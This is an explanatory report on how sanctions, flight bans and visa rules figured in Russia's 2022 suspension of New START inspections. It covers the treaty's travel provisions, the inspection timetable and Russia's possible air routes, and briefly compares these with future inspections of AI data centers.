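# Sanctions, airspace closures and visa barriers as obstacles to reciprocal arms control inspections

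## New START inspections and the dispute of August 2022

Many arms control treaties let each side send inspectors onto the other's territory to check that it is keeping its promises. Such inspections are reciprocal when both parties have the same right to inspect under the same rules, so each is sometimes the inspecting party, which sends the team, and sometimes the inspected party, which receives it. To get there, inspectors need an aircraft, a route through other countries' airspace, visas and a way to pay for fuel and lodging. Sanctions or flight bans can interfere with any of these, even if nobody drafted them with inspectors in mind.

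In August 2022 Russia closed its nuclear sites to American inspectors, who had access under New START, the two countries' 2010 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons. Russia argued that Western restrictions imposed after its invasion of Ukraine kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States. The United States replied that nothing prevented them from coming. Inspections never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Mutual inspections of data centers under a future agreement between states to limit AI would face the same difficulty if the parties had sanctions or flight bans in place against each other.

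### What New START limited and what inspectors could see

The two presidents signed New START in Prague in April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. It covered strategic weapons, meaning those with the range to strike the other country's homeland: land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, in its edition of January 2025, gives the ceilings that bound each party from February 2018:

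- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers
- 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not

When these limits took full effect, both countries' strategic forces were at their lowest level in five decades, according to the Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future*.

New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry. It counted a missile by the number of reentry vehicles actually mounted on it. A reentry vehicle is the hardened body that protects a warhead as it reenters the atmosphere. Some missiles can carry several under a single nose cone, and two missiles that look identical from above may carry different numbers. Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers quite well, but they cannot detect how many reentry vehicles are inside a nose cone.

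The treaty supplemented satellite monitoring with declarations, notifications and inspections. Twice a year, each party declared its totals, including the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. Between declarations, it notified the other when a missile moved or changed status, and every missile and bomber had its own identifying number. Inspectors checked samples of the declared data. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a survey in the American Journal of International Law, reports that the parties had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications by February 2023.

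Each side could conduct 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and eight were Type Two inspections, at places such as storage sites and test ranges that held only non-deployed ones. Inspectors counted warheads during Type One inspections. In the procedure the U.S. State Department describes, the hosts told the arriving inspectors how many reentry vehicles were on each deployed missile at the base. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts let them view its front end and count the reentry vehicles. Because the hosts had to declare a figure for every missile before they knew which one the inspectors would choose, a false figure for any missile carried some risk of exposure.

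The treaty obliged each party to admit the other's inspectors. Politically, this was an exchange. A government that lets a rival's officers into its missile bases gives up some secrecy, and in return it gets to inspect the rival's bases. If only one side can travel, the other gives up secrecy and gets nothing in return, and its military will soon ask why it should continue. Russian officials called the principle parity, meaning that both sides should be equally able to use their treaty rights. *Russia Further Pauses New START Inspections* (Bugos 2022) reports that a White House spokesperson used a milder phrase for much the same idea in August 2022, "mutually beneficial inspections."

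The United States wanted to check warhead counts, while Russia wanted to inspect 56 Trident missile launchers and 41 B-52H bombers. The United States said these no longer counted under the treaty because it had converted them, but Russia had complained about them for years. According to *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023), Moscow said it could not confirm the conversions, and Washington replied that it had exhibited the converted items and that Russia could examine them as the treaty allowed.

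### The sequence of events

The dispute grew out of a pause that both governments had wanted.

- March 2020. The two governments agreed to stop inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic. From mid-2021 they discussed how to restart them, without reaching agreement.
- February and March 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February. Within about a week the European Union, Britain, Canada and the United States had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft. Washington also broke off its regular talks with Moscow on strategic stability, though the two sides kept discussing inspections.
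- June 2022. The United States decided not to renew the mutual pause and declared itself ready to host Russian inspectors. Mallory Stewart, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, later dated Russia's refusal of access from this month, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2023).
- 8 August 2022. The United States gave notice that it intended to carry out an inspection in Russia. Russia responded by withdrawing all its sites from inspection, citing a treaty clause on temporary exemptions. The American Journal of International Law survey puts the Russian response on the following day, but the Russian Foreign Ministry's own announcement carries the date of 8 August.
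- 28 November 2022. Russia called off a meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC), the body in which the two sides dealt with questions about carrying out the treaty. The session was to open in Cairo the next day, with inspections as a main topic. The commission had last met in October 2021, as PBS's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections* records.
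- 31 January 2023. The State Department reported to Congress that Russia was not complying with the treaty, on two counts: it had refused inspections, and it had failed to hold the commission meeting within the 45 days that the treaty's protocol allowed.
- 21 February 2023. President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. A week later Russia stopped sending data and notifications under the treaty.
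- 5 February 2026. New START expired.

In Cairo, the parties might still have dealt with the travel complaints one at a time, in the forum that the treaty provided for them. Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister responsible for arms control, at first called the decision a postponement. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, reported at the time that he gave both technical and political reasons, including the war, and remarked that arms control was not "immune" to world events. He also said that the decision came from "the political level." Russia then declined to set a new date.

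In September 2022, Washington made any negotiation of a successor treaty conditional on the return of inspections, Bugos (2022) reported in *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*. After the noncompliance finding, three senior Democratic senators who had supported arms control with Russia warned that Russia's record under New START would be critical when the Senate considered any later treaty.

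New START had a clause on withdrawal but none on suspension. The United States considered Putin's suspension of the treaty invalid, and Russia therefore still bound by the treaty and in breach of it. It responded with what international lawyers call countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state takes to induce another to return to its obligations. It withheld its own data update in March 2023, and in June it stopped sending most notifications and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Russia said throughout that it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits until the treaty expired.

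### The Russian statement of 8 August 2022

Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022) charged that Washington wanted to restart inspections "without prior arrangement" and on terms that gave the United States unilateral advantages while in practice depriving Russia of its right to inspect. It supported this general charge with five more specific claims.

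The first concerned ordinary air travel. The ministry said that restrictions inspired by Washington had stopped normal flights between Russia and the United States. Inspectors could therefore no longer book direct commercial flights.

The second was that allies and partners of the United States had closed their airspace to the Russian planes that carried inspection teams to American points of entry, the airports where the treaty required inspectors to arrive. The ministry said it had raised the matter with the countries concerned and received no answer.

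Russia's third complaint was that countries along possible routes had tightened their visa requirements, creating "additional difficulties" for inspectors and flight crews. In its statement of 8 August, Russia objected only to the visa rules of these transit countries, but press accounts have sometimes been imprecise about this. In September 2022, Landay and Lewis reported for Reuters that Russia had said sanctions kept its inspectors from getting US visas.

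The fourth claim was that American inspectors faced no comparable obstacles in travelling to Russia. Much of the argument depends on this claim, because an obstacle that hampered both sides equally would not have breached parity.

The fifth, COVID-19, was different in kind. The ministry cited more than 120,000 new cases and 300 to 400 deaths a day in the United States, and said its priority was the health of inspectors and crews. It applied the same reasoning to American inspectors in Russia. This was an argument for delay on both sides, and it would have held even if every air route had been open.

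The five claims are narrower than the conclusion the ministry drew from them. Three describe obstacles to travel, and third countries largely controlled two of those. The statement does not mention any planned Russian trip that a government had blocked, nor does it say that the United States had refused entry to an inspector or a plane. It ends by saying that the measures were temporary and promising that Russia would cancel them as soon as the parties had solved the problems. The tone had changed six months later, when the ministry's *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023), dated 8 February, gave the travel complaint a single short paragraph among larger grievances over missile defense and the war in Ukraine.

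On 16 August 2022, State Department spokesperson Ned Price called US sanctions "fully compatible" with New START and said that they "don't prevent Russian inspectors from conducting treaty inspections in the United States." By early 2023, the Biden administration had said more specifically that Russian inspectors had the visas they needed, that their designated airplanes had viable routes, and that they could also travel on commercial flights.

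### What the loss of inspections cost

In its last declaration under the treaty, as of 1 September 2022, Russia reported 540 deployed missiles and bombers, against a limit of 700, and 1,549 warheads, one short of the limit of 1,550. Two undeclared reentry vehicles anywhere in the Russian force would therefore have put Russia in breach. The United States had more room, with 1,419 warheads the following March.

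The State Department raised this problem in its January 2023 report. It could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the 1,550-warhead limit throughout 2022, because Russia was close to the limit and because of "our inability to spot-check the accuracy of Russian warhead declarations," a passage that The Washington Times (2023) quoted. The department did not accuse Russia of exceeding the limit, and thought Russia had probably been under it at the end of the year. It classed the matter as a concern, a weaker category than the noncompliance it had found over the closed sites. According to the Arms Control Association, the department also did not consider Russia's noncompliance a threat to US national security.

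Inspecting ten missiles a year was a good way to expose, and so discourage, large-scale cheating, but it could never have certified Russia's total to within one or two warheads. Suppose that one deployed missile in twenty carried more reentry vehicles than Russia had declared for it, and that American teams picked ten missiles at random over the year. The chance of finding at least one false figure would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If half the missiles were overloaded, the chance would be about 99.9 percent. If the whole excess were on one missile among several hundred, the inspectors would most likely never find it. The U.S. State Department acknowledged in 2025 that inspections and data together would not have removed all uncertainty about Russia's exact number, though it called the missing information "uniquely valuable."

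After February 2023 the United States lost Russia's twice-yearly declarations and its notifications, in addition to the spot checks. Without them it had no fresh Russian figures to check and could no longer follow missiles as they moved in and out of service. The department still had high confidence, presumably from satellites and other intelligence, that Russia had done nothing on a large scale above the limits in 2024. But it thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. Russia lost its view of American missiles and of the converted launchers and bombers it had long complained about.

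### The position in December 2026

No treaty now gives either country the right to inspect the other's strategic nuclear forces, and neither side's inspectors have made a New START visit since the pause of March 2020. Putin had offered to keep observing New START's central limits after the treaty expired, to leave time for a new agreement. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), the group's head, Daryl Kimball, recounts that President Donald Trump turned the offer down. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a "new era" of arms control that would include China.

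Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. When the six months were up, the Moscow business daily Kommersant reported little progress. A source in its article *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) said that there was no dialogue between the two countries and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

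On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen. They declared that they would "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks," but gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently rejected three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries. Asked the next day whether arms control talks would resume, Ryabkov said the meeting might prove a starting point, but he saw no grounds to expect a formal dialogue, either with the United States alone or with both the United States and China, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026).

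## The treaty's travel rules for inspectors

Under New START, inspectors who gave the minimum notice had to reach the base they chose within 60 hours of announcing their visit. Ordinary visa applications and requests to enter foreign airspace can take weeks, so the two governments agreed on nearly everything in advance, including who could come, in what aircraft, by which route and to which airport. Most of these rules were in the treaty's Protocol and the attached *Annex on Inspection Activities*. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a commentary that the US government prepared for the Senate, gives the reasons for many of them.

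### Inspectors, aircrew and visas

Each party kept a list of up to 300 inspectors, all of them its own citizens, and sent no more than ten on any one inspection. At least two members of each team had to speak the hosts' language. Each party also kept a separate list of aircrew, which could be any length, but an airplane bringing inspectors could carry no more than ten crew members, or 15 if it needed repairs and the hosts consented.

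The parties had to exchange their first lists within 25 days of the treaty's entry into force on 5 February 2011. Each then had 30 days to issue visas and any other documents the listed people needed. The lists were therefore due by 2 March and the visas by 1 April, five days before inspections could begin.

The visas had to be valid for at least 24 months, so inspectors already held them before anyone planned a particular trip. When a team announced a visit, the host government had no visa application to decide on or delay.

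A government could turn down a proposed inspector on only three grounds:

- The person was under indictment for a crime on its territory.
- The person had a criminal conviction, or the government had previously expelled them.
- The government had already had the person removed from the list for breaking the inspection rules.

Being under sanctions was not one of these grounds, so a Russian officer whose assets the United States had frozen still qualified as an inspector unless one of the three also applied. Expulsion was probably the ground most open to political use, since governments often expel embassy staff in a crisis. A country that had expelled a military attaché as an alleged spy could refuse to let the same person return as an inspector.

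The inspected party could also object to an inspector it had already accepted if it later found that one of the grounds for objection applied or that the inspector had broken the rules. The other party then had to recall the inspector promptly and remove them from its list.

Aircrew had much less protection than inspectors. The inspected party could reject a pilot or mechanic for any reason, when the name first appeared or at any time afterwards. In theory, it could therefore stop a team from flying without objecting to any of the inspectors. But rejecting one crew after another would have been hard to reconcile with its general duty under the Protocol to facilitate the other side's inspections.

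Each side could amend its lists at most once every 45 days, and each amendment could add no more than 30 inspectors and 25 aircrew. Replacing all 300 inspectors would have taken ten amendments over at least 405 days. But a party choosing teams of ten from a list of 300 rarely depended on any one person. Inspections could therefore have continued despite trouble over a few visas, although a problem that affected every Russian passport holder could have halted them.

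On the hosts' territory, inspectors and aircrew had privileges and immunities modeled on those of diplomats. These also covered their papers and correspondence. They had to obey local law and could not do business for personal profit. Their immunity for official acts continued after they went home, so a government could not prosecute an inspector during a later private visit for something done on duty.

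### Aircraft, clearance and routes

Most of the transport rules concerned inspection airplanes, which each party used to fly its own teams to the other country. These airplanes were inviolable while carrying a team to and from the point of entry, so the host country could not search or seize them.

Within five days of the treaty's entry into force, each party told the other which types of airplane it meant to use. If the other party did not object within ten days, the type counted as agreed. Either party could later add or replace types, but a change normally took effect only after three months, and any disagreement went to the BCC. If sanctions had cut off spare parts for an agreed type, for instance, the party using it would normally have had to wait three months to switch to a new one.

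A state normally decides case by case whether a foreign government's aircraft may enter its airspace. New START replaced these decisions with standing diplomatic clearance numbers, which each party issued for the other's inspection airplanes and renewed every year. Call signs were also fixed in advance. American inspection airplanes used the word START and a number in the odd hundreds, such as 100 or 300, and Russian ones used START and a number in the even hundreds. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the negotiators dropped the word "New" because START alone was easier for crews and air traffic controllers to say.

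The inspected party chose the routes that inspection airplanes had to follow to its points of entry, and the treaty database listed them. The inspected party could change a route on 30 days' notice. In 2022, the United States could therefore have offered Russian airplanes a route from another direction if they could still reach American airspace that way, but it could not set a route through another country's airspace.

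The inspecting party filed a flight plan for each flight at least six hours before the airplane was due to leave its last airfield outside the inspected party's airspace. The inspected party had to approve the plan at least three hours before departure, and the *Annex on Inspection Activities* required the approval to come in time for the team to land on schedule. This left the inspected party little room to reconsider the visit.

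Inspectors also had the right to take regularly scheduled commercial flights to any point of entry that airlines served. The Protocol did not restrict them to direct flights or to the two countries' own airlines, so a Russian team could have changed planes in a third country and still arrived as the treaty required. But the Protocol's special rules for aircraft did not apply to airliners, so they had neither inviolability nor standing clearance under New START. The treaty also did not oblige any airline to keep flying, so inspectors could use this right only while scheduled services continued.

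The Protocol also allowed inspectors to travel on an aircraft making an observation flight under the Open Skies Treaty, a separate agreement on unarmed flights over members' territory. By 2022 this was no longer an option, because the United States had left that treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

### Two points of entry in each country

Each party had two points of entry. American teams entered Russia through Moscow or through Ulan-Ude, near Lake Baikal in Siberia. The database assigned every inspection site to one point of entry, and a team could choose only sites assigned to the one where it had landed.

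After the team leader named a base for a Type One inspection, the hosts had to tell the team how many deployed missiles or bombers were there. If fewer than 50 percent of the base's land-based missiles, fewer than 30 percent of its submarine-launched missiles or fewer than 70 percent of its bombers were present, the team could inspect anyway, pick another site assigned to the same point of entry, or go home without using up one of its yearly inspections.

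If a flight ban cut off one point of entry, inspectors therefore could not reach any of the sites assigned to it, even if they could easily reach the other point of entry. The inspected party would know this, so a government inclined to cheat could do so at those sites without fear of a visit. The inspecting party could not make up for the missed inspections by visiting the remaining sites more often.

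Only the host country could move one of its points of entry. It had to announce the change in one of the treaty's twice-yearly data updates, and the change took effect three months later. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* attributes the delay to the other side's need to plan flights and train aircrews. If a route closed just after an update, a new airport might not have been available for about nine months, unless the parties agreed to act faster.

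### The inspection clock

The inspecting party had to announce a team's arrival at least 32 hours ahead, and during normal working hours. Suppose that it did so at nine o'clock on a Monday morning, with the minimum notice, and that the last leg of the journey took ten hours. With all times in one time zone, the latest permitted times would have been these:

| Step | Rule | Time in the example |
|---|---|---|
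| Inspecting party announces the team's arrival | At least 32 hours before landing | Monday 09:00 |
| Inspecting party files its flight plan | At least 6 hours before leaving the last airfield | Tuesday 01:00 |
| Inspected party approves the plan | At least 3 hours before that departure | Tuesday 04:00 |
| Airplane leaves the last airfield | | Tuesday 07:00 |
| Team lands at the point of entry | | Tuesday 17:00 |
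| Team leader names the site | Within 4 hours of landing | Tuesday 21:00 |
| Hosts restrict movements at the site | Within 1 hour of the naming | Tuesday 22:00 |
| Team reaches the site | Within 24 hours of the naming | Wednesday 21:00 |
| Hosts finish briefing the team | Within 1 hour of its arrival at the site | Wednesday 22:00 |

The hosts would have had 36 hours' notice of the inspectors' visit before the team had to name the site it wanted to see. They then had up to 24 hours to get the team there.

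Early inspections followed this timetable. In 2011, Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota, which keeps Minuteman III missiles in silos, hosted ten Russian inspectors on 24 hours' notice for its first New START inspection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START Comes to Minot*. In February 2012, a Russian team arrived in the United States just as an American team reached Moscow, both for the first inspections of the treaty's second year. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's acting arms control chief, as saying that when the Russians announced an inspection, the Americans would often announce theirs about a day later. Neither side could have kept up that pace if it had needed new visas and clearances for each trip.

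A team could also inspect a second site on the same trip. Its leader had to announce this plan when naming the first site, but did not have to name the second until the first inspection was nearly over. If the team returned to the point of entry between inspections, it had another four hours there to name the second site, and the hosts again had 24 hours to take the team there. The team had to leave the country within 24 hours of its final return to the point of entry. By inspecting two sites on every trip, a party that found travel difficult could have completed a full year's 18 inspections in nine trips.

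### Why the timing of a delay mattered

Flight bans lengthen the inspectors' journey before landing. During that time, the inspected party knows that a team is coming and can tell from the point of entry roughly which sites it might inspect, but not which of them it will choose. An eight-hour detour would tire the team and make its government pay for more fuel, but it would not help the hosts work out where the team is going.

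A delay after the naming is more dangerous, because the hosts then know exactly where to hide something. The Protocol dealt with this partly through the 24-hour limit on transport and partly by freezing activity at the chosen base. Under the *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the hosts had one hour to put the freeze in place. After that they could not:

- remove missiles, mobile launchers, bombers, or any container or closed vehicle big enough to hide an item subject to inspection
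- open closed silo doors or the closed hatches of submarine launch tubes
- start taking missiles out of their launchers, or start mounting or removing reentry vehicles
- move missile submarines out of the waters marked on the base's diagram, or into dry dock

Until the inspectors arrived, no one from their side was at the base to enforce the freeze. Satellites might detect an open silo or a departing submarine, but they could not monitor every building for a whole day. The 24-hour limit was a compromise. The American commentary says the negotiators chose it so that hosts could transport inspectors safely and fewer teams would miss the deadline because of bad weather or transport problems.

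One exception to the timetable shows the same concern for secrecy, because it added time before the hosts knew where the team was going. Sealed containers at the points of entry held sets of radiation detectors, which inspectors could use to confirm that an object on a missile was not nuclear. If all the containers showed signs of tampering, the team could examine the equipment before it named a site. This could delay the naming by up to 12 hours and extend the whole journey in the example from 60 hours to 72.

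Long warning before landing could still help a government that was cheating. It would know where its own violations were, so with 32 hours' notice it could try to put those sites in order without knowing which site the inspectors would choose. A week's notice would make that easier, and the government could get it if a transit state, a third country on the inspectors' route, took a week to grant overflight permission and told the inspected party about the request. The government would, however, have to repeat the clean-up before every visit that could expose those sites, each time with some chance that satellites would see it. A few more hours in the air would change little, but weeks of negotiation over a route would give away much of the surprise.

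### No duty on transit states

These rules bound only the United States and Russia. Each promised inspectors visas for its own territory, clearance for its airspace and immunity within its borders. Inspectors began their official duties under the treaty when they arrived at the point of entry. While they were in transit through a third country, New START did not require that country's government to recognize their status as inspectors.

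The negotiators knew that teams might stop on the way, since the deadlines for flight plans were measured from the last airfield before the inspected party's airspace. Under the earlier START treaty, American teams had travelled to western Russia through Darmstadt in Germany and to eastern Russia through Yokota Air Base in Japan. Germany and Japan, both American allies, cooperated under arrangements outside the treaty. Russia had to make its own arrangements with the countries between its airfields and the United States, several of which were also American allies.

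A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so European countries and Canada did not violate New START when they closed their airspace in 2022. The treaty could have required the United States and Russia to ask transit states for permission on each other's behalf, or to provide another route if one closed, but it had no specific rule of either kind. Russia could argue that, under the general duty to facilitate inspections, Washington should have persuaded its allies to let Russian teams through. The United States could answer that the Protocol listed what each party owed a travelling team, and that every item on the list concerned that party's own territory. The United States could honor every visa and clearance it had issued even if no Russian inspection airplane could reach its border.

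## Closed airspace and the routes that remained

Shortly after the invasion of Ukraine, about forty countries closed their airspace to Russian aircraft, according to Transport Canada's *Canada’s Preparedness and Response to Potential Threats from Russia*, a set of briefing answers for a Canadian parliamentary committee. They included Canada, Britain, Norway, Iceland and every member of the European Union. The shortest path from Moscow to Washington crosses Scandinavia, Iceland and eastern Canada, so Russian inspectors lost their most direct route. Any remaining route depended on the exceptions to each ban and on how much of the journey a plane could make over open sea.

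The bans changed less for government aircraft than for airliners. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the basic treaty on international aviation, a state controls the airspace above its land and its territorial sea, which can reach 12 nautical miles (22 kilometers) from the coast. State aircraft, meaning those in military, customs or police service, have always needed permission to enter another country's airspace. A Russian military transport carrying inspectors would have needed clearance from Canada even in 2019, but after February 2022 Canada had a declared policy of refusal.

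### The American ban

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) closed American airspace to Russian aircraft on the evening of 2 March 2022. FAA's *Prohibition on Russian Flight Operations in the Territorial Airspace of the U.S* (2022) applied to Russian airlines, all aircraft on the Russian register, any aircraft operated for a Russian citizen's benefit and, explicitly, all Russian state aircraft, including inspection airplanes. One exception was for state aircraft with diplomatic clearance from the State Department. New START already obliged the United States to give Russian inspection airplanes standing clearance, so this exception plainly covered them.

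Two details of the notice might still have worried a Russian planner. First, every flight under an exception also needed "appropriate economic authorization" from the Department of Transportation. Read literally, this added a second American permit that New START did not mention, though inspection flights may have needed none because the authorization is for commercial air service. Second, the notice warned that fighters might intercept an aircraft that broke the rules and that officers might detain its crew for questioning, so a Russian captain would have wanted to be sure that air traffic controllers knew about the clearance.

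The FAA removed the first difficulty in a later version of the notice, which took effect on 23 November 2022. This version required the Transportation Department's approval only for humanitarian and search-and-rescue flights, and listed cleared state aircraft as a separate exception with no further condition.

There is also some evidence that the standing clearances stayed valid throughout the dispute. When Washington revoked the Russian inspectors' visas in June 2023, it also revoked the clearance numbers for their airplanes, which would have been pointless if the clearances had already lapsed.

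### The European, British and Canadian bans

The Council of the European Union adopted *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/334* (2022) on 28 February. Its Article 3d prohibits three groups of aircraft from landing in, taking off from or flying over EU territory: those that Russian airlines operate, those on the Russian register, and those registered elsewhere that a Russian person, company or other body owns, charters or controls. The article does not mention state aircraft, but Russia's long-range government jets carry civil registrations and so fall into the second group. It is less clear whether the ban covers military transports outside the civil register, but they needed permission from each country anyway.

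Article 3d makes an exception for emergencies and lets a national authority approve flights for humanitarian purposes or any other purpose "consistent with the objectives of this Regulation." An arms control flight could arguably qualify, because the regulation was a response to Russia's actions against Ukraine, and flying ten inspectors to North Dakota would not help the Russian army or earn Russia money. An official could still refuse on the grounds that the Council had not listed treaty inspections and that it was up to the official to judge whether a flight was consistent with the sanctions.

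A government could grant permission without the other members' consent and only had to inform them and the European Commission within two weeks. But each permission covered only the granting country's territory, so a flight across Finland and Sweden needed permission from both. The wording also suggests that governments had to decide case by case, since the authority must determine that "such landing, take-off or overflight" is required.

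The permission also had to be in place before a team filed its flight plan. Europe's Network Manager, which coordinates flight plans across the continent, must reject any plan for a flight over EU territory that would violate the ban. Under New START, a team could file as little as six hours before the last leg of its journey, which left little time to argue with a national ministry over a rejection.

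The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, lists the exceptions to the flight ban in its guidance for pilots and operators. One covers Russians who fly private planes for recreation within the EU, if the planes have no more than four seats and a maximum take-off weight of two tonnes. There is no separate exception for treaty inspections.

One of Britain's two overlapping sets of rules was *The Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019*. As amended in March 2022, the regulations bar Russian aircraft from flying over or landing in the United Kingdom and make it an offence for an operator or captain to ignore the ban. An aircraft counts as Russian if it is on the Russian register, or if a person connected with Russia or under British sanctions owns, charters or operates it. Like the EU's definition, this one does not mention state aircraft, but it covers a government jet with a Russian registration.

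In mid-July 2022, three weeks before Russia closed its sites, the only exceptions in force covered safety and obeying official directions. For example, *The Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* allowed a landing if failing to land would endanger the aircraft or the people on board. For anything else, a Russian operator needed a permit, called an "aircraft licence", which the UK government (2022) had created at the end of March.

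The other set of rules, *The Air Navigation (Restriction of Flying) (Russian Aircraft) Regulations 2022* (2022), closed British airspace to the same aircraft unless the transport secretary or one of two air traffic control centers gave permission. Ministers could have let an inspection flight through, but neither set of rules listed arms control as a reason to do so.

On 27 February, the Government of Canada (2022) closed its airspace, including that above its territorial waters, to all Russian aircraft operators until further notice. The notice to pilots, which the air traffic control company NAV CANADA reproduced, covered every aircraft registered in Russia or controlled by a person connected with Russia, and contained no exceptions.

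In practice, Canada at first let humanitarian flights through. It withdrew that concession in March, according to MooseJawToday's *Canada tightens ban on Russian aircraft to include humanitarian flights* (2022), after an official accused Aeroflot of falsely claiming humanitarian status for a flight across Canada on the day the ban began. Canada could still waive its own notice, but Russia had no published ground for requesting a waiver.

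| Airspace | State aircraft | Exceptions | Inspection flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Named in the ban | State Department clearance, authorized humanitarian and rescue flights, emergencies | Plainly within an exception |
| European Union | Not named, but the ban covers any aircraft on the Russian register | Emergencies, national permission for humanitarian or other consistent purposes | Possible, at each country's discretion |
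| United Kingdom | Not named, but the ban covers any aircraft on the Russian register | Safety landings, official directions, permits | Possible with permits, on no stated grounds |
| Canada | Not named, but the ban covers any aircraft on the Russian register | None in the notice | No exception |

Russia's complaint therefore described the allies' rules accurately, because none of the allies had written an exception that clearly applied to inspectors.

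### Routes over the open sea

The two American points of entry were Washington in the east and the San Francisco area in the west. Travis Air Force Base is about 70 kilometers northeast of San Francisco. Conrad (2021) reported in *The last levee* that the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which carried out American inspections and escorted Russian ones, had an office there that helped Russian teams check US weapons. Each American base could receive inspectors through only one of the two entry points, so Russia needed a way to reach both.

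Flights to the United States also required aircraft with enough range. The U.S. State Department's *Types of Inspection Airplanes*, an annex to the earlier START treaty, lists the Il-62 and Il-96 airliners and the Il-76 military transport as the Russian types for these flights. New START had its own list, which Russia could extend. An Il-96 can fly roughly 11,000 kilometers, and the later Il-62M can fly nearly as far with a light load. An Il-76 can fly only about 4,000 kilometers with a full load of cargo, but it could have flown farther carrying just ten inspectors and its crew.

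The simplest way to avoid third countries was to leave from the Russian Far East. A plane from Petropavlovsk-Kamchatsky can cross the Bering Sea and Alaska's Aleutian Islands, then fly southeast over the open Pacific to California, staying several hundred kilometers off the Canadian coast. The distance is about 6,100 kilometers, or a little over seven hours at airliner speed. To reach Washington, the plane could turn inland south of the Canadian border and cross the northern United States, for a total of about 9,200 kilometers.

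A plane from Moscow could also go around Europe. It would fly north over Russia to the Barents Sea, round the top of Norway, pass between Iceland and the Faroe Islands, and then keep out to sea around Newfoundland and Nova Scotia until it reached the American coast. Transport Canada confirmed that the Canadian ban did not stop Russian aircraft from flying over the high seas of the North Atlantic, even where Canadian controllers manage the traffic.

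The table compares these routes with the shortest ones. The distances are rough calculations that ignore wind and the detours that controllers may impose.

| Journey | Countries crossed besides Russia and the United States | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow to Washington, shortest path | Several, including Iceland and Canada | 7,800 km |
| Moscow to Washington around Norway and Canada | None | 9,100 km |
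| Moscow to the San Francisco area, shortest path | Several, including Canada | 9,400 km |
| Moscow to the San Francisco area with a stop in Kamchatka | None | 12,800 km |
| Kamchatka to Washington by the Pacific | None | 9,200 km |

The Atlantic detour added about 1,300 kilometers, or an hour and a half. Flying to California via Kamchatka added about 3,400 kilometers and four hours, plus the time on the ground. A full year's inspections, at two sites per trip, required nine return journeys, which would have added about 30 hours of flying if all went via the Atlantic or about 75 if all went via Kamchatka.

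Inspectors could also have taken the detour through Kamchatka without giving American officials more warning. The leg from Moscow lay entirely inside Russia, so a team could have flown to Kamchatka first and announced its visit from there, with the same 32 hours' notice as before.

The remaining routes would work only if the United States offered corridors through its own airspace that connected with them. Changing the corridors took only 30 days' notice, so the United States could have done so well before the meeting planned for Cairo. An Il-76 would have had little or no fuel margin on the longest legs and might have had to refuel in Alaska, which also required American consent.

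Emergencies were a more serious concern on the Atlantic route, where a plane with a failing engine might have to land in Norway, Iceland or Canada. Aircraft in distress can generally expect permission to land, but they may not be allowed to leave. In evidence to the House of Commons of Canada, officials described a Russian-operated Antonov cargo plane that landed in Toronto just before the ban took effect. Canada then refused to let it take off because the flight out would have violated the ban. A plane on government business would have had a stronger claim to leave than the Antonov, which was a commercial aircraft, but New START made inspection airplanes inviolable only in the United States and Russia. On the Pacific route, many of the emergency airfields were in Alaska, where the treaty applied.

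The strongest official support for the Russian position comes from Transport Canada, which wrote that its ban "effectively cut off viable access for Russian airlines to the United States." But an airline has to sell enough tickets to cover its fuel, while a government sending ten inspectors a few times a year can accept a detour that would make a scheduled service unprofitable.

### Russian government flights in practice

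Several flights by senior Russian officials and diplomats show how the bans worked for government aircraft.

The clearest case of closed airspace stopping an official trip came in June 2022, when Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov called off a visit to Serbia after Bulgaria, North Macedonia and Montenegro refused to let his plane through. Serbia had not closed its airspace to Russia, but it is landlocked, and most of its neighbors had closed theirs. The case partly supports Russia's complaint, because it shows that European governments would turn away an official aircraft on a diplomatic mission. It is a poor guide to the route to the United States, which can be approached over two oceans and faces Russia across the Bering Strait.

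Lavrov reached New York that September for the United Nations General Assembly, about six weeks after Russia closed its nuclear sites to inspectors. He went again in April 2023 to chair the Security Council. According to press accounts, he took a long detour around closed European airspace on these trips. His aircraft was an Il-96, one of the types the START treaty had listed for inspectors.

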